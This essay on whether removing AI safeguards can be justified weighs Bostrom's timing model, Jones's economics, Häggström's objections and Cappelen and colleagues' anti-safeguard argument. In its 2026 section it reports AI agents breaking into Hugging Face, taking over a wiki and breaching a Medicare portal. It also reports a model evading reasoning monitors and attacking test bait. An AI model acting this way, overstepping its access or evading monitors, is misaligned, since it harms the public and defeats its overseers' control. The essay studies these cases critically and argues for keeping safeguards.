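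Individual thresholds vary much more than this. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should want the delay only if it cuts the risk by about nine points, while a healthy 20-year-old should welcome it for any reduction at all. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would launch sooner. He rejects the view that people who reach seventy have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would favour longer waits. His reason is that old age is unappealing mainly because of ill health, which superintelligence might cure.

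### Why a case for speed is not a case for removal

In all these calculations, the only reason to accept a higher risk is that lowering it takes time. That reason disappears if the safeguard is already built or the developer can add it without delaying the launch. Leaving out a safeguard that lowers the risk from 12% to 10% would then shorten the average person's expected life by 28 years (2% × 1,400) without bringing superintelligence any sooner. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions, and is as impatient as he is, should therefore want that safeguard in place.

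A safeguard can also reduce the benefit of superintelligence by blocking some of what the system could do. In this example, removing the safeguard would be worthwhile only if it destroyed more than about 2.2% of the whole benefit, since 90% of 97.8 is 88. A filter that hindered some researchers would be unlikely to destroy that much, but one that prevented the system from working on medicine at all easily could. In that case, the developer should look for a better filter.

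Removing safety constraints might bring superintelligence closer, for example if a developer published the weights of a powerful model and outside researchers built on it. About five million people die each month, so by the calculation above, bringing a successful superintelligence forward by a month would justify roughly 0.05 percentage points of extra extinction risk, or about one chance in 2,000. The developer would need good evidence for both the time gained and the added risk, and a month is a lot to attribute to one release when rivals may soon publish something similar.

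Publishing the weights would also interfere with the second half of Bostrom's policy, the pause before deployment, when he expects researchers to probe the system and build oversight into it. Anyone with enough computing power could skip the pause, and a failed test would come too late to change the decision to publish.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) offers a less flattering comparison than surgery. A taxi driver sees a bridge starting to open and suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström applies this to the release of new AI models in general, though he acknowledges that a model can do far more good than saving five minutes. A developer that drops a monitoring system to meet a launch date is a lot like the driver. A developer that drops a filter because it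 is holding up a cure for a common cancer is more like the surgeon, provided that the filter really is the obstacle.

### How much risk greater wealth is worth

Most of the benefits that companies promise from AI are economic. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk those benefits would justify. He first imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer for each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. At the start, a 1% chance of losing everything is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% the AI adds, so the AI is worth running. If the yearly risk were 2%, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and people should switch the AI off immediately.

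As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further wealth, and at some point the risk stops being worth it. That point depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If every doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If wealth loses value faster, so that there is a limit to how good money can make life, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration.

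A second version of his model calculates what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking. Economists use a number, here called γ (gamma), to describe how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of wealth adds the same benefit, and if it is higher, there is a limit to the total benefit wealth can bring.

| How fast extra wealth loses value | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Wealth becomes unlimited at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
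|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 3, a society shouldn't accept even a 3% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, because people who are already comfortable would gain so little from it. If γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a higher value of γ. But if AI also halves the death rate, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the tolerable risk rises above 25% at either value. Longer life makes such a difference because people lose the same thing in extinction as in ordinary death.

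Despite their different headline figures, Jones and Bostrom both find that large risks can be worth taking for much longer lives. Jones also finds that they are seldom worth taking for money alone. If removing a safety constraint would mainly bring cheaper software or a larger market share, the low figures in the first column apply. Even those cover the whole transition to an economy growing at 10% a year, so the share attributable to any one removal would be much smaller.

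His model also shows why people might reasonably disagree. Extra income is worth more to the poor, so they have more reason than the rich to gamble on growth. This is a reason for taking some risks, though it assumes that the poor would receive the new wealth.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's timing model takes a person-affecting view, one that counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. An impersonal view also counts people who would exist only if humanity survives, which makes extinction far worse because it prevents all of their lives. Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom, which he describes as conservative, of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth.

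With that number, cutting extinction risk by only six in a billion would save as many lives in expectation as would be lost during the year's delay, about 62 million. On the person-affecting view, the safeguard had to cut the risk by 0.6 percentage points, about a million times as much. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

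Two things weaken this conclusion. The calculation treats a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person who dies, which defenders of the person-affecting view deny. Humanity also faces other extinction risks while it waits, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which superintelligence might reduce. If those risks total 0.1% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile on the impersonal view only if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is much higher than six in a billion, but well below 0.6 percentage points.

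When Jones gives more weight to the distant future, the tolerable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90%, because every future generation gets the longer lives as well. But his model compares using AI now with never using it. If people could wait and develop it more safely, later generations would still get the longer lives, and the case for taking such a risk now would mostly disappear. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the better choice while safety work can still reduce the risk.

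Few people hold either view in its pure form. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader calculated how long people could wait if they cared slightly about future generations and would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the selfish optimum had been a wait of eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy allows a wait of 11 years, which lowers the risk to about 6% and still leaves the average person expecting to live for about a thousand years. This seems to me the most damaging result for using the model to guide policy, because a small change in values changes the answer so much.

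### Bostrom's replies to his critics

Other readers thought the whole exercise was misconceived, and some called ignoring future people a monstrous basis for a decision about extinction. Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible one and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations, so the view is closer to actual politics than its critics admit. The view may match how governments budget, but a government that spends little on distant generations may still care whether they exist.

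He also played down the most quoted number, a 97% risk. He wrote that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to that level, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. In the fuller models, even a lifespan of a billion years would not always favour an immediate launch.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the model measures people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks most people would be appalled to hear that a thousand-year life was worth a 20% chance of an AI apocalypse, or even a 1% chance. Bostrom does discuss one such preference, people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out because caring about one's children favours a later launch and caring about one's parents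 favours an earlier one. He concedes that he has left people's wish for humanity to continue for possible future work. This is a large omission, since people alive now have this wish and it ought to count even on a person-affecting view.

A further objection is that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence under the control of cruel people, or with cruel aims of its own, could keep people alive in misery, so a low risk of extinction would not be enough to justify a launch. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, in the simplest model a launch is worthwhile only if the good outcome is more likely than the miserable one by about three percentage points.

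Readers also asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He models a sharp fall in the death rate and finds that it lengthens the best pause, but he does not say how likely this is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to have any pause come as late as possible. He also said that if people were safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

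### The Faust parameter

Some people state the risk they would accept without calculating it. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, describes his "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. It is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 2%.

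Some readers mistook this for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. When pressed, he also gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He has since become less confident. In a later post on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update".

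Häggström objects that a risk tolerable for one release can't also be tolerable for every release. If a developer may take a 2% risk of extinction with one model, it can presumably take the same risk with the next, and so can its competitors. The chance of surviving n releases is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after 10 releases and 49% after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

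This assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the danger lies mostly in one shared flaw, such as a training method that all developers use, then surviving the first release is evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But each new model is also more capable than the last, so a flaw that was harmless in one could be disastrous in another. The true total is probably between 2% and the figure for independent risks, and a developer that judges each removal separately won't account for it. Aaronson's 2% was the risk in a single bargain with an extraordinary reward, and an ordinary product release offers nothing comparable.

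Even a much smaller risk can produce a large expected death toll when it falls on everyone. Häggström considers a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001, or 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He gives this figure great weight but won't call the release wrong on that basis alone, because philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities of vast losses.

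At Bostrom's daily toll, 8,000 people die in a little over an hour. If a release brought a successful superintelligence forward by even two hours, it would save more existing people in expectation than it put at risk. If removing constraints doesn't bring superintelligence any closer, it has to save those 8,000 lives in some other way, and the developer should be able to explain how.

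## The argument that safeguards make the eventual failure worse

Bostrom and Häggström disagree about how much risk is worth taking, but both assume that safeguards lower it. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safeguards may raise it. A safeguard that delays a failure without preventing it gives the system time to become more powerful, so the failure does more damage when it comes. The three philosophers published the final version of this argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI threatens humanity's existence, so they are not complacent about the danger. If they are right, someone who removes a safeguard could claim to be protecting people.

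### The climber and the chalk

A rock climber is four feet off the ground, and a friend watching her is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will get her higher but won't stop the fall, and a fall that would now break a few bones could later kill her. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk. They think the same reasoning applies to AI if four premises are true:

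1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would work too.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
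4. Common decency: if you expect an act to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

The second and third premises are about averages, so a few exceptions don't refute them. The climber might fall from high up onto pillows or from low down onto spikes, but higher falls are still worse on average. The argument also doesn't apply to all safety measures. Sterilising scalpels doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking doors doesn't make burglars more powerful.

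OpenAI's model Astra shows how the third premise could be true. It is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for hacking ability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the stronger protections that came with the model's release on 3 September. The company's rules would have barred the release without these protections, so the safeguards allowed a more dangerous model to be released.

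But the same rules had delayed Astra by several weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Safeguards can slow development as well as make the next step acceptable. The third premise holds only if the second effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

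### A toy model

Suppose the harm from a failure equals the square of the system's power. Without safeguards, the system first fails at power 2 and does 4 units of harm. With safeguards, it first fails at power 5 and does 25 units. If failure is certain either way, the safeguards make the outcome about six times worse.

Safeguards might also prevent failure altogether. If they do so with probability p, they break even when

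(1 − p) × 25 = 4

which gives p = 84%. If other measures halve the damage of the later failure to 12.5, safeguards need only a 68% chance of preventing it.

The argument assumes that the unguarded system fails once and then stops doing harm. If people clean up after the failure at power 2 and carry on, the system may fail again at powers 3, 4 and 5. The total harm is then 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 54, more than twice the harm with safeguards, which reverses the conclusion. This result doesn't depend on squaring the power, because four failures ending at power 5 are worse than a single failure at power 5 however fast harm grows with power.

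The argument therefore depends on the early failure changing what people do next. Suppose the failure at power 2 makes people stop for good with probability s, and otherwise all three later failures follow. The expected harm without safeguards is then 4 + 50 × (1 − s), which is below 25 only if s is more than 58%. If instead each failure has the same independent chance of ending development, that chance must be at least about 33% for the expected harm to be below 25.

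| Policy and result | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| No safeguards; one failure at power 2, and then development stops | 4 |
| Safeguards; certain failure at power 5 | 25 |
| Safeguards with an 84% chance of preventing failure | 4 |
| Safeguards with a 68% chance of preventing failure, and half the damage if they don't | 4 |
| No safeguards; failures at powers 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 54 |
| Safeguards; development stops at power 2 | Less than 4 |

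In the last row, the safeguards only have to work on a weak system, which they do by assumption. Even if they sometimes failed, the expected harm would be below 4. Stopping would also forgo any benefits of a stronger system, but the model leaves out benefits for every policy.

### Whether safety can outrun danger

People who reject the first premise think safeguards can prevent a catastrophic failure indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "optimism". They argue that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because AI systems will be more powerful by the time the next one comes. Safety therefore has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will.

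The first is bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as the people who write the code, the regulators who set the rules or the switch that cuts the power. The whole system can't be more reliable than those parts, however good the rest of it is. Testing has the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

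The second is the perfection barrier. Each further improvement in safety is harder than the one before, just as hitting the middle tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so attempts succeeded about a fifth as often. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would then still have to get past the filters.

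Some optimists expect AI itself to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that even if safety and danger grow equally fast on average, one will sometimes get ahead of the other, which they call equilibrium fluctuation. If both keep growing, danger has to get ahead only once to cause a disaster, and the later that happens, the worse the disaster will be. Astra is a small example of uneven progress. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors check, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when told to.

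These are good reasons to think that safeguards will never be perfect, but they don't make catastrophe certain. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% this year and halves every year, the total risk stays below 2% forever. If it stays at 1% a year, the total reaches about 63% in a century. Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends on something close to the second case, in which human fallibility keeps the yearly risk from falling below some minimum. That may be true, but a plausible guess about the next hundred years isn't enough to justify letting an AI system fail.

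### Softer falls

The mitigation reply accepts that failure will happen and tries to limit the damage. In the toy model, if failure is certain, mitigation would have to remove 84% of the damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for very powerful AI, since damage is usually harder to repair than to cause, and deaths can't be reversed at all. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes extremely fine control.

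They add that mitigation could do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. In their example, harm is the square of a system's power when it fails, so a system certain to fail at power 5 does 25 units of harm. A system equally likely to fail at power 3 or power 7 fails at the same average power, but its expected harm is (9 + 49) ÷ 2, or 29. The arithmetic is right, but they offer no evidence that real mitigation measures would spread out failures in this way.

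They also concede an important exception. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. They write that climbing with handles could be a great idea, because falling from higher up would no longer be worse.

Several AI safeguards limit how far a failure can go. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A developer can also withdraw a closed model. The argument applies better to trained refusals, which make a powerful model acceptable to release but do little once someone gets past them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both monitoring and the power to withdraw the model, and the anti-safety argument gives no reason to do that.

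### More than one fall

The reply that Cappelen and colleagues call holism is to consider the first failure together with everything that follows. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it cuts total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, but it also means that the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Judging by that attack alone would lead to the absurd conclusion that the police should let the village be destroyed. For the same reason, the toy model's conclusion reverses when the unguarded system keeps failing.

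Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later attacks will happen no matter what the police do. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safeguards could also bring the final disaster closer, because AI that seems safe attracts investment, which speeds up development. They end by agreeing that the matter is complicated, a weaker position than the one they started from.

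Another form of holism is the view that even if AI eventually causes a catastrophe, it might cure enough disease first to be worth it. Cappelen and colleagues call this a dangerous gamble, since an AI that can cure cancer can also design a virus. Bostrom and Jones try to work out the odds, but neither gives a reason to leave out a working safeguard.

A third form defends safeguards on the grounds that people learn from failure, and the larger failure that comes after a period of safety might teach them more. A climber who gets a bruise may learn nothing, while one who breaks an ankle changes how she climbs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that the worse fall would end all climbing forever while the milder one would not. They think this somewhat naive but admit they have no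 decisive objection.

### Stopping the climb

The climber's friend would do better to persuade her to come down than to give or refuse her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues compare safeguards only with no safeguards, and treat the growth of AI's power as beyond anyone's control. But many people who worry about AI want developers to pause or stop, and the third premise is false of a pause. A pause makes AI less powerful at any given date, and so less powerful if it fails then. In the toy model, keeping the safeguards and stopping at power 2 beats both policies the argument compares.

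A defender could answer that nobody can stop a worldwide race, so the only real choice is whether it proceeds with or without safeguards. That may be true for an outside researcher deciding whether to invent a new safety technique, but the developer of a particular model can hold that model back. A developer who releases a system without safeguards is more like a climber who throws away her chalk and keeps going than like a friend who declines to help.

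Cappelen and colleagues don't recommend releasing unguarded systems. The policies they say might follow from their argument include bans on some kinds of AI research, limits on hardware and less work on certain kinds of safety. The first two restrict how powerful AI becomes, and only the third involves doing without safeguards. Even then, declining to develop a new safeguard is much less drastic than removing one that already protects the public.

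The argument also gets weaker the later anyone acts on it. If a system is already at power 4, removing its safeguards risks a failure that does 16 units of harm, so keeping them is better if they have more than a 36% chance of preventing the failure at power 5. If the safeguards would instead hold until power 10, the threshold would be 84% again. But once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a later failure can hardly be much worse, unless it brings something worse than death. The most advanced systems, which are the ones in dispute, may already be too powerful to fail harmlessly.

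### Accidents that prompt restraint

The argument now rests on the hope that a bad enough accident would make people stop. Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne develop this idea in a follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful systems, humanity might ban them, the systems might have no goal that requires destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. They regard accidents as one of the more plausible routes to a ban.

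They illustrate this with what they call the Crucial Scenario. An AI system is about to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and developers build a stronger system that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further research in time.

Not every accident would have this effect. A small one is likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban. A huge one would be persuasive, but it may never happen, or it may leave few survivors to act on it. AI must also clearly be the cause, and the accident must be hard to blame on human error or on a fault that engineers can fix. Past accidents have had mixed effects. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured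 no one but set back American nuclear power for decades. Yet cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger. The three want humanity to be safe from AI for thousands of years, and none of their examples of successful learning has lasted nearly that long.

Under their own method, small changes in the estimates determine whether weaker safeguards would lower or raise the risk. They multiply the chances that each of the four routes fails, given that the earlier ones have. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. Suppose that weaker safeguards cause accidents that raise the chance of a ban from 50% to 60%, but also lower the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous systems from 50% to 40%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. A reduction of a quarter of a percentage point matters a lot when eight billion lives are at stake, but it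 is far smaller than the uncertainty in each of the four guesses. If the accidents raised the chance of a ban by only five points, the risk would rise to 6.75%.

In their replies to critics, published in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reject using their paper to justify removing safeguards. They favour "accident leveraging", which means working hard for a ban after an accident. They say this doesn't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which is knowingly failing to prevent one when one would ordinarily be expected to help. A developer that removes a safeguard in the hope of a useful accident would be doing one or the other. Whether it may sacrifice some people to warn the rest also depends on people's rights, so counting lives can't settle the question.

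Two of the critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that mass unemployment could serve as the warning, so rapid automation might make a ban more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that unrest over machines has usually delayed them rather than stopped them, and that workers protesting in America have little influence on policy in China. Giving up AI also becomes harder as an economy depends more on it. Kate Vredenburgh raises the separate problem that the danger may build up too gradually for any single year's developments to cause alarm. The three philosophers agree with this as a point about politics, though they think an ideally cautious society would still stop at some threshold.

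### What followed the incidents of 2026

The hope of learning from failure had a limited test in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, until it had safer arrangements. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model because of its hacking skills.

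The pause had limits. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI said throughout that it would eventually release Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September, 52 days after the break-in ended. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow its restraint. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days before OpenAI announced the pause that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

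OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because of signs that Astra had reached the critical level, for which its rules already required stronger safeguards. It remained cautious after the summer. On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

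After the incident, OpenAI improved its safeguards. Before July, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools, but it then made such monitoring mandatory for all its stronger models. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been taking when they escaped, adding bait that a model could attack instead of doing the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. The improved safeguards helped to justify releasing a more powerful model. According to the anti-safety argument, this is how safeguards make the eventual failure worse.

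The test with the bait also shows that people can learn from a failure that hurts nobody. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves accept that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. A monitor that stops an attack and records it produces a near-accident and evidence of what the model tried to do. Removing the monitor gives up the protection and much of the evidence.

Other people can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI knew for weeks but said nothing publicly until outside researchers published their findings in September. It explained that the incident was similar to ones it had already shared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over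 a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. An unguarded model run on a private computer may leave no such history.

Publicity did produce more openness. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour, and Fortune's October story *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that it had published 19 cases by then, most of them from May or June. Two outside firms also published technical reports on the July break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But when two members of Congress asked OpenAI after that break-in whether it knew of similar cases, it refused to answer, according to one of them, Pat Ryan, cited in Fortune.

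Governments mostly used powers they already had. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry could lead to penalties or new commitments, but it is much less severe than a ban.

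A policy can easily look like a response to an earlier accident. In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and on 15 July the government announced national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese Government, 2026). The government didn't learn of the breach until September, so the breach can't have caused the announcement or led to the committee on AI that Baker McKenzie (2026) described in August. The prime minister later called the breach "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown.

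By early December, the incidents had led to a pause of several weeks at one company, better monitoring, more disclosure and several official inquiries, but no government had banned the development of stronger models. In the toy model, unguarded failures do less harm than safeguards only if each failure has about a one-in-three chance of ending development. None of the nineteen published cases led to a permanent halt, which is evidence against odds that high, although most were too minor and too similar to count as separate tests.

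None of these incidents comes near the 10,000 deaths that Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure, so the response in 2026 is no evidence of how people would react to a failure that large. Laws also take more than a few months to pass, and the inquiries may still lead to some. But the response does count against the most appealing version of the argument, in which a small early failure frightens everyone into stopping. If small failures lead only to repairs, anyone who removes safeguards as a warning has to hope for a large failure, and most of the people it killed would have had no part in the decision.

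## Rights, consent and duties to those affected

A person who dies because a developer removed a safeguard has a complaint, and deontologists hold that the complaint stands even if the decision saved more people than it killed. But removing a safeguard is rarely certain to harm anyone. It usually exposes many people to a small chance of harm, and philosophers have found it hard to say when that wrongs them.

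### Why risk is a problem for rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked: if killing someone violates their rights, how small a chance of killing them also does? Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers: any chance, only a certainty, or any chance above some limit.

If exposing someone to any risk of harm violates their rights, then almost everything people do violates someone's rights, including driving. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, observes that even making toast carries some risk, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem". But if an action violates rights only when it is certain to cause harm, almost any risk is acceptable, because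 hardly anything people do is certain to kill.

A ban on all risk and a ban only on actions certain to cause harm both fail to distinguish releasing a model with safeguards from releasing it without them. The first forbids both releases, because even a well-guarded model might help a murderer, and the second permits both. Huemer's example of a criminal court shows how large numbers make the problem worse. A court that requires absolute certainty will never convict anyone, but one that accepts slightly less will eventually punish innocent people, even if it is nearly certain in every case. Similarly, if a developer has a billion users, a harm that is very unlikely in any one conversation may be almost certain to happen in at least one.

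### Limits on acceptable risk

One possible compromise is to give people a right only against risks above a certain limit, such as a 1% risk of death. Nozick objected that traditional theories of rights have no place for such a limit, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, replies that a small chance of a large harm need not be treated like a small harm, but he agrees that a theory of rights provides no basis for choosing the limit.

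Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a further difficulty with allowing an act whenever its risk of wronging someone is below a fixed limit. Tarsney sets it out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting its skier. You may shoot a skier who is trying to kill, but never one who hasn't noticed the danger. If each skier has a 0.9% chance of being innocent and the limit is 1%, you may shoot either one. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, so you may not shoot both. In the same way, a developer could get a dangerous removal of safety constraints under the limit by splitting it into two steps that are each below it.

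Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that rights protect each skier, not the pair, and neither skier has more than a 0.9% chance of being wrongly shot. Tarsney also judges each shot separately, but acknowledges a problem with doing so. You may shoot the skiers one at a time, but if a single bullet must hit both or neither, you may not fire, because that one choice carries a 1.8% risk of wrongly shooting someone.

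These replies don't help a developer much. The skiers are different people, whereas removing safety constraints twice from a widely used model endangers the same people both times. Each of those people faces a total risk of 1.8%, so even someone who considers only individuals should add the two risks together.

Choosing the number is also hard. Tarsney derives one from the case of someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than seeing any game, and breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon. If the chance that they promised is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, so there is no reason to prefer the game. Below 50%, this argument no longer rules out the game.

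A 50% limit is far too lax for serious harms. Tarsney acknowledges that a judge should still worry about a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and presents his result as a minimum that other principles could tighten. He also warns that varying the limit with the seriousness of the harm comes close to an expected-value calculation. Nobody defends removing a safeguard when doing so carries a 50% risk of killing people, so his derivation doesn't settle the disputed cases.

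A limit on each person's risk also favours spreading the danger across more people. Smith discusses an example from another philosopher, David McCarthy, in which a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour or in a river with a million people downstream. Dumping it in the pond exposes the neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Dumping it in the river exposes each person to only a one-in-a-million chance, but if those chances are independent, the probability that somebody is harmed is about 63%. If the limit is one in 500,000, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. Publishing a model's weights resembles using the river, while lending the model to a few organisations is more like using the pond, so such a limit could favour publication even if publication hurt more people.

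Spreading a risk over many people sometimes seems better than concentrating it on one. Hansson imagines a gas leak that a factory can stop by sending in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or by venting the gas over 10,000 people, who each have a 0.1% chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average and sending the repairman would kill 0.9, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him. People seem to care about both the total harm and how much of the danger falls on any one person, and a single limit can't reflect both.

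### Compensation and responsibility

Nozick's account of when risky conduct may be forbidden relied partly on compensation. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains his view of people who want to enforce their own rights instead of joining the main protective agency. The agency may forbid their private justice because it would endanger their neighbours, but it must compensate them for the loss. Nozick took the same view of an epileptic who may not drive because he might have a seizure. Driving is an ordinary and important activity, so the people made safer by the ban owe him compensation.

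If a government forbids a developer to publish a model's weights, the public may owe something to people who had a serious use for them, such as researchers who wanted to adapt the model to a neglected language. Supervised access at a low price might be enough.

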